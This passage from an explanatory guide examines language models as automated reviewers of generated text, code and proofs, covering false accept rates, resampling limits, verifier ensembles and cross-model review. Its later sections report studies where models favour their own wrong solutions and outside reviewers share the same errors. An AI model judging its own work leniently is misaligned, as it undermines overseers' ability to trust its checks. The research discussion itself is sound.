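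The calculations also assume that each new bad draft has its own chance of passing. A reviewer that reliably recognises the mixed-up kettles would reject all of these drafts, leaving the product without a notice until the budget ran out. But each draft words the mistake differently, so the more attempts the generator makes, the more likely it is to produce a version the reviewer misses.

### The ceiling on resampling

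*The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that a reviewer that sometimes accepts wrong outputs caps the accuracy of resampling, however many attempts the model makes. More attempts raise the chance that the reviewer accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted output is right. If a strong model's first answers are more accurate than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling, even with unlimited computing power. The cap disappears only if the reviewer never accepts a bad output, as with a program that checks formal proofs.

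Their evidence came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The unit tests supplied with each problem acted as the reviewer, and much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, provided ground truth. In one problem, a function had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

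Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Weaker models had a larger share of their accepted solutions fail the fuller tests. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many solutions they generated. Problems with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

They then gave one point for a correct accepted solution, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and gave zero points when no solution passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The best limit varied by model because the share of wrong solutions rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, which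 had a higher best limit when the penalty was low.

To explain the rise, Stroebl and colleagues built a model with two levels of task difficulty, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones. By their formulas, an accepted solution is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. Accuracy falls because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard.

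The models in these experiments are now old, and the reviewer was a set of unit tests rather than a language model. The argument is arithmetic and applies to any generator, but the numbers change with each one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that stronger generators' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, so the retailer should measure the false accept rate again whenever it changes generators. This is consistent with the finding about weak models, because a weak model produces so many wrong outputs that they can make up a larger share of what passes, even if each one is less likely to pass.

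### What later work found

Human checks have since confirmed that solutions accepted later are worse. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program compared the final answers with a key. Mathematicians then examined 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from.

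When the first two attempts included both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were bad. That rose to 35% when the first acceptance came on the third or fourth attempt, and to 49% when it came between the fifth and the eighth. The 28% figure excludes problems on which both attempts were accepted, so it probably overstates the rate for early acceptances. Two language models that judged solutions from the last group found only 24% and 13% of them bad, so a second model reviewer would have missed many of the bad solutions.

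The program compared only final answers, so many of these bad solutions presumably reached the right number by faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied such cases directly in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They generated many solutions per problem with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models, used a reward model (a model trained to score answers) to select one, and had people check the selected solution for skipped steps, faulty logic and miscalculations.

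Accuracy generally rose with more attempts by either measure, but the gap between automatic and human scores persisted. The gap was wider on harder problems and in general-purpose models than in models trained for mathematics. It most affected pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of *N* answers matches the key. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to produce long chains of reasoning, so the rates may differ in current systems. A right answer with faulty reasoning is good enough for someone who needs only the number, but not for a publisher of worked solutions.

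Even a low false accept rate can be too high when the generator rarely succeeds. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) simulated pipelines in which many problems share a budget averaging 16 attempts per problem, and each problem leaves the queue once the verifier accepts an answer. On the hardest sets, where the models succeeded in only 1% to 9% of attempts, a false accept rate of 5% was enough for most of the hopeless problems to leave the queue with a wrong answer. Wrongly rejecting 20% of correct answers did little harm, because the generator could produce another.

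A program that resamples should therefore use a stricter reviewer than one that filters. In the difficult case in which a fifth of prompts always fail, the lenient mathematics reviewer from *Checking the Checkers* would have released good outputs for 80% of prompts and bad ones for 17% after five attempts. The strict reviewer would have released good outputs for 79% and bad ones for 2%. Its many false alarms require extra attempts but lose almost no good outputs, provided that it doesn't reject every good output for the same prompt.

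Bae also found a benefit in giving up on hopeless problems. With a perfect verifier, a policy that used a related model's past results to decide which problems to give more attempts raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Without such a record, no policy did better than taking the unsolved problems in turn. Difficulty estimates based on the text of the problem helped little with the weakest models. The retailer, which often writes notices from similar data sheets, could record which ones repeatedly fail and take them out of the queue.

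### Combining weak reviewers to choose among candidates

A program can generate many candidates and release the best one instead of stopping at the first accepted output, so an early false accept doesn't end the search. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that does this with 33 reward models and language-model judges, none of which is reliable alone.

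Weaver first puts all the scores on a common scale and turns them into pass or fail votes. It drops verifiers whose pass rates are implausible, such as those that accept nearly everything on a set where few answers are right. The remaining verifiers should not count equally, but measuring each one's error rates directly would take many labelled answers. Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, the share of answers that both pass is:

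*aT*₁*T*₂ + (1 − *a*)*F*₁*F*₂

The program gets *a* from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions. It then searches for the error rates that best reproduce the observed agreement across all pairs of verifiers. It uses those rates to calculate the probability that each candidate is correct, and releases the candidate with the highest probability.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B. The first answer was correct 68.4% of the time on average, and a majority vote reached 72.2%. Weaver reached 87.7%, which closed about 79% of the gap between majority voting and the 91.9% that a perfect choice among the 100 answers would have scored. Weighting mattered a great deal, since a simple average of ten highly ranked reward models scored only 69.1%.

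With a smaller generator, Llama 3.1 8B, and verifiers of similar size, Weaver scored 70.0%, closing only about 32% of the gap between majority voting (57.2%) and a perfect choice (97.4%). But the 97.4% probably exaggerates what any reviewer could achieve. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the small model was right 28% of the time, barely better than guessing. At least one of its 100 answers was right on 95% of the questions, as would happen with random guesses. A reviewer can't select a well-reasoned answer if the model only guessed the right letter.

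It is unclear how many labels Weaver needs, because the paper's tests gave different results. In one, average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 87.5% as the labelled share went from 1% to 5%, while another showed no difference. The method also assumes that verifiers err independently. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found little correlation between their verifiers' scores, but *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

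Running 33 verifiers on 100 candidates takes a lot of computation, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model on the combined scores that kept about 98% of the accuracy with a fraction of the computation. Weaver also always releases a candidate, even when all 100 are wrong. The retailer could withhold the notice when the highest estimated probability is too low, but the experiments tested only the choice among candidates.

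### Withholding, resampling or passing to a person

The right response to a rejection depends on what each outcome is worth. Suppose a good notice earns the retailer £5, a bad one costs £20 in complaints and corrections, and a missing one earns nothing. A person can check a draft and fix any errors for £2. The table gives the results for 1,000 products in the difficult case, where the generator always fails on a fifth of the data sheets and the reviewer passes 95% of good notices and 30% of bad ones. The results exclude the cost of the model calls and assume that the person makes no mistakes.

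| Policy | Good notices released | Bad notices released | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every first draft | 800 | 200 | £0 |
| Withhold rejected drafts | 760 | 60 | £2,600 |
| Resample once, then withhold | 798 | 102 | £1,950 |
| Resample without limit | 800 | 200 | £0 |
| Pass rejected drafts to a person | 940 | 60 | £3,140 |
| Have a person check every draft | 1,000 | 0 | £3,000 |

If every data sheet were equally difficult, resampling without limit would instead produce 927 good notices and 73 bad ones, worth about £3,170, and would narrowly beat passing the rejected drafts to a person.

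The same costs determine whether to release an output accepted on a given attempt. If a good output earns *B* and a bad one costs *C*, releasing it is better than withholding it when its chance of being good exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), which is 80% here. If a person can check and fix the output for *H*, and *H* is less than *B*, the chance has to exceed 1 − *H*/(*B* + *C*), or 92%. Outputs accepted on the first attempt are good 92.7% of the time, just above this higher threshold. In the difficult case, fewer than half of those accepted on the second attempt are good, so those notices should go to a person, or stay unpublished if nobody is available.

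The retailer can find out which case applies by resampling a batch of rejected drafts once and having people label the new notices that the reviewer accepts. If the share of good notices is about the same as among first-attempt acceptances, the failures are mostly bad luck and resampling is worthwhile. If the share is much lower, the program should stop after the first attempt and send the data sheets for rejected drafts to a person.

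## Deciding whether the task suits a model reviewer

These calculations use the reviewer's error rates, which depend heavily on what the reviewer can check an output against. A program can check some requirements. Others need a reviewer to read the output, but it can cite evidence, such as a line in the data sheet or a false step in a proof. For the rest, the reviewer has only its own judgement.

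A single output can involve all of these. For the kettle notice, code can settle four of the five requirements, and the data sheet provides the evidence for the fifth. If the retailer also required the notice to appeal to customers, neither code nor the data sheet could settle whether it did. The retailer should therefore classify each requirement separately by asking what would prove an objection right.

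### What a program can decide

A correctly written word counter never passes a 104-word notice and always returns the same result for the same text, while a model reviewer guarantees neither. Because the counter's false accept rate is zero, the retailer can also resample or revise notices until they pass without letting long ones through.

*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates English reading passages at a chosen length and one of five difficulty levels. Code decides whether to accept each passage. Each level is a range of US school grades (Level 2 is grades 8 to 10), and a program calculates a passage's grade by averaging the results of four standard readability formulas.

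If a passage falls outside its range, the program has the model replace words, restructure sentences or both. It keeps the edit only if the new grade is inside the range or closer to its centre, and only if enough of the original content remains. To check the content, it calculates the share of the source's named entities, numbers and main keywords that still appear, and combines the three shares into a weighted score that must be at least 0.72. The loop runs for at most five rounds.

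With a single prompt and no feedback on difficulty, three models hit the right difficulty range between 21.1% and 31.6% of the time over 114 passages. In the loop, the hit rate was between 92.5% and 98.8% over 240 runs, and the average run took fewer than two rounds of edits. Of the two models in both tests, GPT-5 mini went from 31.6% to 92.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 21.1% to 98.8%. The single-prompt errors were also consistent, which made them easier to correct. Passages were too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the others, by roughly 9 to 12 grades at the top two.

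Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair. The single prompt had to produce a passage from scratch, while the loop adapted an existing one that might already have been close to its target. The loop also edits until the passage gets the right score on a readability formula, and success is then measured with the same formula. This is a problem because readability formulas only approximate how hard people find a text, and nobody tested the passages on readers. It wouldn't be a problem for a word limit, where the count itself is the requirement.

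The content check also has a gap. It would pass an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", because every name and number stays the same. A model reviewer given the source passage could look for such changes, and would do this better if it didn't also have to count words.

*Magenta* (2026) divides the work this way for mathematical proofs. Its pipeline writes a version of each solution in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. But a valid Lean proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one in the original problem, or omit part of the informal argument. For the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, a model judge therefore compared the original problem and the informal solution with the Lean version. A solution counted as complete only if it passed both the Lean check and the model judge's review.

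### Code review

Tests can settle how code behaves in the cases they cover, but they can miss a lot, as they did with the HumanEval function that passed its original tests while mishandling decimals. A reviewer can look for faults the tests missed, and the code provides evidence for or against each objection.

An early attempt was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that it caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but also reported more that didn't exist. Making the model list more problems increased the number of both real and false bugs it reported. People who used its criticisms caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

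*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later put into everyday use to comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Most earlier systems saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This made them fast, but they could miss a change that looked correct in isolation and broke code elsewhere that depended on it.

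GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code, probably because it could investigate a suspicion before reporting it. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. Changing its instructions mostly traded missed problems for false alarms or the reverse, depending on whether it was told to report every possible finding or only the most certain and serious ones.

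OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer reports) to gain precision (the share of its reports that are correct). Its reasoning was that developers will bypass a reviewer that wastes their time, however many bugs it could have found. Let *p* be the chance that a comment is correct, *S* the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *A* the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth posting if:

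*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*A* > 0

If a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five, the comment is worth posting when it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. A style comment that saves two minutes and takes three to check isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be right.

False alarms matter less when no developer has to read the comments. OpenAI accepts them in the automated checks it uses when training its code-writing models, because it wants to catch as many mistakes as possible. A retailer that resamples rejected notices is closer to this case, since a false alarm only means generating another draft.

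Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

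These figures show that developers find the reviewer useful, but they don't reliably measure its accuracy. A developer may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken comment, especially if Codex makes the change, or may leave a real but minor fault alone. The developers who react may not be typical. Most importantly, developers can't react to comments the reviewer failed to make, so the figures don't measure how many faults remained in the 64% of Codex pull requests that drew no comment. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but they give no numbers.

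They came closer to ground truth by testing the reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones even when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code, though cutting its token budget reduced its performance more on model-written code than on human-written code. However, an earlier version of the reviewer had originally found these faults, so the test leaves out any that both versions would miss. To measure the false accept rate, people would have to examine a random sample of the changes the reviewer didn't comment on, ideally writing a test to reproduce each fault they found.

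### Mathematical proof

Proofs suit a model reviewer unusually well because much of the evidence is in the text. A reviewer can check each step against the earlier ones without a reference solution, and a single invalid step that the writer can't repair makes the proof fail. A bare answer to an arithmetic problem has no steps to check, and revising such answers without an answer key often made them worse.

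*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used one model for every role. The model writes a solution, tries to improve it, then checks it step by step and lists critical errors separately from gaps in the justification. An optional check removes mistaken objections from the list before the model revises the solution. The cycle repeats, and the pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five separate reviews.

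In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to review mathematical proofs, rewarding it for matching mathematicians' scores. But a reviewer can give a bad proof the right low score for an invented reason, so they also trained a second reviewer to judge whether the reported faults were real. Training the first reviewer with this feedback raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the second reviewer, and its scores stayed just as accurate.

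The final model both writes and reviews proofs. For hard problems, it starts with 64 proofs and reviews each 64 times, or 4,096 reviews before the first revision. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 reviews.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adapted this design to three versions of NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, a version fine-tuned on examples of proofs and reviews, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. Together they write 384 proofs for each problem. The two specially trained versions then review every proof eight times each, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 reviews give it full marks. If none passes, the system revises up to 16 of the best proofs using the critiques. The process runs for at most eight rounds, including the first.

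The table includes two other contests, the International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. MathArena is a project that tests models on recent competitions.

| Pipeline and contest | Without the pipeline | With the pipeline | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang, IMO 2025 | 21.4% to 38.1%, best of 32 attempts | 5 of 6 problems with each of three models | No official grades; proofs published |
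| Huang and Yang, IMC 2025 | 57.7% | 94.5% | MathArena |
| Shao and colleagues, IMO 2025 | – | 5 of 6 problems | Mathematical experts |
| Shao and colleagues, Putnam 2024 | – | 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |
| Moshkov and colleagues, IMO 2026 | – | 30 of 42 points | Official IMO graders |

These are strong results. The best human score on that Putnam was 90, and 30 points was enough for a gold medal at the 2026 IMO. But all three pipelines use far more computation than a single attempt, which explains some of their success.

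Huang and Yang's IMO baseline already gave the model 32 attempts per problem and let it choose which one to submit, so a handful of extra attempts is unlikely to explain the jump. But they don't state how many times they ran their pipeline, so the comparison may not have used equal compute. Some of the gain may also come from the self-improvement step, which happens before any formal review. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used all 32,768 of its thinking tokens on the first draft, and the self-improvement step gave it a fresh allowance. Huang and Yang saw the solutions improve noticeably at that step.

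Moshkov and colleagues provide better evidence on sampling. They used 30 practice problems worth 210 points, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as graders. The top-ranked proofs from 128 first attempts per problem by the reinforcement-learning version earned 135 points. Doubling the attempts raised the score to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version instead took about the same extra computation and raised the score to 159, because the fine-tuned version solved problems that the other could not.

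The full first round, with all three versions, scored 158 points, and the complete system scored 188. The later rounds therefore added about 30 points, far more than the four gained by doubling one version's attempts, though this estimate is rough because the two totals come from different ways of ranking the proofs. The later rounds also produced many more proofs than the doubling did. There was no control in which the models revised their best earlier attempts without critiques, so it is unclear how much the critiques themselves contributed.

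At the contest, the system earned full marks on four problems. For three of these, it accepted a proof in the first round, so the reviewers helped by picking out a good proof from hundreds. The fourth took one round of revision. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours for all six problems.

The reviewers could do this because they were extremely strict. In a sample of 300 practice proofs, weighted toward difficult cases, the 16-review rule passed 23 of about 123 correct proofs and only 2 of about 177 incorrect ones, a false accept rate of 1.1%. Requiring full marks in just 14 of the 16 reviews would have raised that rate to 17%. A false accept would have ended the search, but rejecting so many correct proofs did limited harm because they stayed in the pool and the system could still revise them or submit one at the end.

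Two incorrect proofs passed repeated review. The graders gave one of them no points, and a simple counterexample refuted its conclusion, but all three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all eight of their reviews.

The 1.1% figure may also be too low, because it was measured against verdicts from other models. At the IMO, both the system's own reviewers and the models from other companies gave its proofs about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Even in this favourable case, models from different companies can overlook the same faults, so a pipeline's owner still needs some human grades.

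### Judgement without evidence

A reviewer has much less information to work with when judging whether a research idea is good. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models judged whether research proposals were sound. On 327 proposals that experts had also judged from the text alone, the models on average passed 91% of the sound proposals, but also 65% of the unsound ones. If half the proposals were sound, only 58% of those that passed such a reviewer would be sound.

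With a harsher prompt, the models caught about 85% of the unsound proposals. But their combined score, which weights sound and unsound proposals equally, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they must also have rejected many sound proposals.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers had reported strong confidence.

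Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on other tasks, scored close to chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

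With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of about ten points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. The human figure is also uncertain because it combines scores from researchers who had not always read both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had made a serious effort. The reader thought that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable had used few tokens and could not search the web. The models might well do better with more time or with a discussion stage like the one the researchers had.

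A more serious problem with the labels is that the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering. Some of their disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, which could be resolved by checking the text, but others were about how well a technique would work. Where experts disagree that much, a pipeline's owner has no firm ground truth for measuring a reviewer's error rates or correcting for them.

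The retailer would face the same difficulty with its rule that a notice must appeal to customers. It could replace the rule with one a reader can check, such as requiring the first sentence to name the kettle's main use, or it could publish two versions and compare sales. Otherwise, a model's opinion that the notice is unappealing is a weak reason to withhold it.

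## Choosing the reviewer: same model, fresh session, different model or several

When a requirement needs a model reviewer, as the rule against unsupported claims does, the retailer must choose a model. Suppose a model wrote the kettle notice during a long conversation, and the retailer has been asking it in that same conversation whether the notice meets the standard. Sending the notice to a more expensive model from another company changes three things at once: the review happens in a new session without the earlier conversation, the reviewer has different training, and it may be better at the task.

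If the new arrangement catches more faults, the retailer can't tell which change was responsible. This matters because a new session costs little, and can even be cheaper than continuing a long conversation, while a stronger model may cost several times as much per call.

### A new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) studied how the choice of session affects review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days, and another credited a protocol to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

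Opus 4.6 reviewed each text twice in the session that had produced it. It also reviewed each text in a new session, either with the original request or with the text alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused these reviews and added three reviewers from other companies, for a total of 900 sessions.

A program matched the reported errors to the planted ones to calculate each reviewer's precision (*P*) and recall (*R*). F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high. The table gives averages over sessions, in percent.

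| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Request and text | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Opus 4.6, new session | Text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and text | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
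| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and text | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and text | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

The fresh review of the text alone scored significantly higher than the repeated review in the old session (28.6% against 21.7%), but it beat a single review in the old session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The fresh review scored 37.2% in the first run but only 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* tested only the first run and claimed a broader advantage, which Song withdrew in the corrected version.

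The repeated review may have scored poorly partly because its prompt included an instruction to concentrate on parts the model had not mentioned before. This could have steered the model away from errors it had already found. The experiment therefore supports using a new session for a second review, but it doesn't show that a new session is better than the old one for a single review.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated one reason why a new session might help. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished response or in the user's message. After the question "What is 1 + 1?", for example, the wrong answer 3 appeared as something the model had just written or as something the user had sent. The model then continued, and Tsui recorded how often it reached the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is:

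1 − (success when the error is the model's own) / (success when the error is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of those in its own response has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models could correct the same errors when they appeared in the user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

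Tsui traces the problem to training examples, most of which show polished answers with no corrections. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

A separate review call puts the kettle notice in the user's message, so it should avoid this blind spot, but the benefit may be small. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model recovered from 91.6% of errors planted in its own arithmetic and 88.9% of those planted in the user's. Most leading models now reason this way, so a new session probably helps them less than it helped the 14 models in the main test.

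### A different model

In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over Opus 4.6 in a new session was not statistically significant. The experiment used only 30 texts, so this doesn't show that the two were equally good. GPT-5.4 found noticeably more of the planted errors, with slightly lower precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work in the original session. Using a different model was evidently not enough to make a weak reviewer useful, but the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of capability, because it tested only one model at each capability level.

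The type of text also seemed to matter. On code, Opus 4.6 in a new session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On tutorials, Opus 4.6 scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%, and all six arrangements with an outside model beat all four with Opus 4.6. A product notice is more like a tutorial than code, which would favour an outside reviewer, but Song did not test these differences for significance.

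An outside reviewer can introduce its own mistakes. A keyword search linked 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false reports to gaps or differences in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these 187 reports claimed that a feature or tool associated with the generator did not exist. A reviewer might similarly object to a product released after its training ended.

The strongest argument for an outside model is that one review by it and one by the original model together caught more errors than two reviews by the original model. In the first run, Opus 4.6 in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new session, found 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant.

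However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 texts where all the calls succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten two Opus reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The figures also come from a favourable run. Across the other combinations, mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews as few as 30.0%.

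The two models tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, but they would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more errors, raising the share to 58.0%.

Song also checked the idea on existing reviews of answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, with Claude 3 Opus as the outside reviewer. One review by the model that wrote the answers and one by Claude 3 Opus together found only half a percentage point more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them, a difference well within the range of chance.

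These results come from one author's work on Korean texts, and nobody audited the matching program. It could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the reviewer described a different problem, and it counted reports of real defects as false if Song had not planted those defects. It also searched for Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 fresh Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted what they found. GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, but there is no record of which directory that was.

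In *Cross-Context Review*, Song excluded 14 failed calls and one full run of same-session reviews. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results, so the model may not have produced them. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review significant.

For the retailer, a bigger limitation is that the experiment measured error detection instead of final adherence. Every text contained five planted errors, so there were no good texts for calculating a true accept rate, and nobody repaired the texts. A fresh Opus review reported 4.5 errors on average, of which 3.1 did not match any planted error. If a pipeline rejected every notice with a reported error, a reviewer like this might cause it to reject most of the good ones.

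### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues did measure decisions to accept or reject. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. (A family is a series such as Qwen3 or Llama 3.)

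Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging their own solutions. They accepted more of the wrong solutions produced by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Training the Qwen3 models to reason raised their average accuracy by 35.4 points but also made them more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

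One explanation is that strong models already do much of the checking as they write their solutions. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error that survived this checking is likely to survive another check by the same model. However, the phrase counts don't show whether the models corrected anything.

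Another possible cause is self-preference, a tendency to judge one's own work more favourably than equally good work by others. Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were in wording and content. The more similar a reviewer's solutions were to the generator's, the more of the generator's wrong answers it accepted. When the reviewer and generator came from different families, more similar solutions also went with a smaller verifier gain.

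This pattern doesn't prove favouritism, because two models that write similar solutions may also lack the same knowledge. They would then overlook the same errors without preferring either model's style. Either problem would let the retailer's bad notices through. Hiding who wrote the notice could reduce favouritism, but only evidence or a better-informed reviewer could make up for missing knowledge.

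Some of the advantage of outside reviewers comes from which models were paired. Verifier gain shrinks as the generator improves, and when the strongest models judged other families, many of the generators were weaker than the reviewers and left more errors to catch. A retailer that already has a strong generator should expect a smaller benefit from changing reviewers than these averages suggest.

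Reviewers also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it. The reviewer in those factual tasks had no data sheet to consult, unlike the one in the retailer's pipeline.

### Errors that different models share

A model from another company can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for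 random choices.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. The most capable reviewers the retailer could choose are therefore also the most likely to share a strong generator's errors. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make two models that gave the right answer appear to share an error.

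A reviewer with a different brand name may also turn out to be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These figures describe how models answer questions, not how they review answers. To see how shared errors affect evaluation, Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. This overrated models less accurate than the grading model, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever both had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A reviewer that can read the reasoning might do better, but one that first works out its own answer and then compares would have the same problem.

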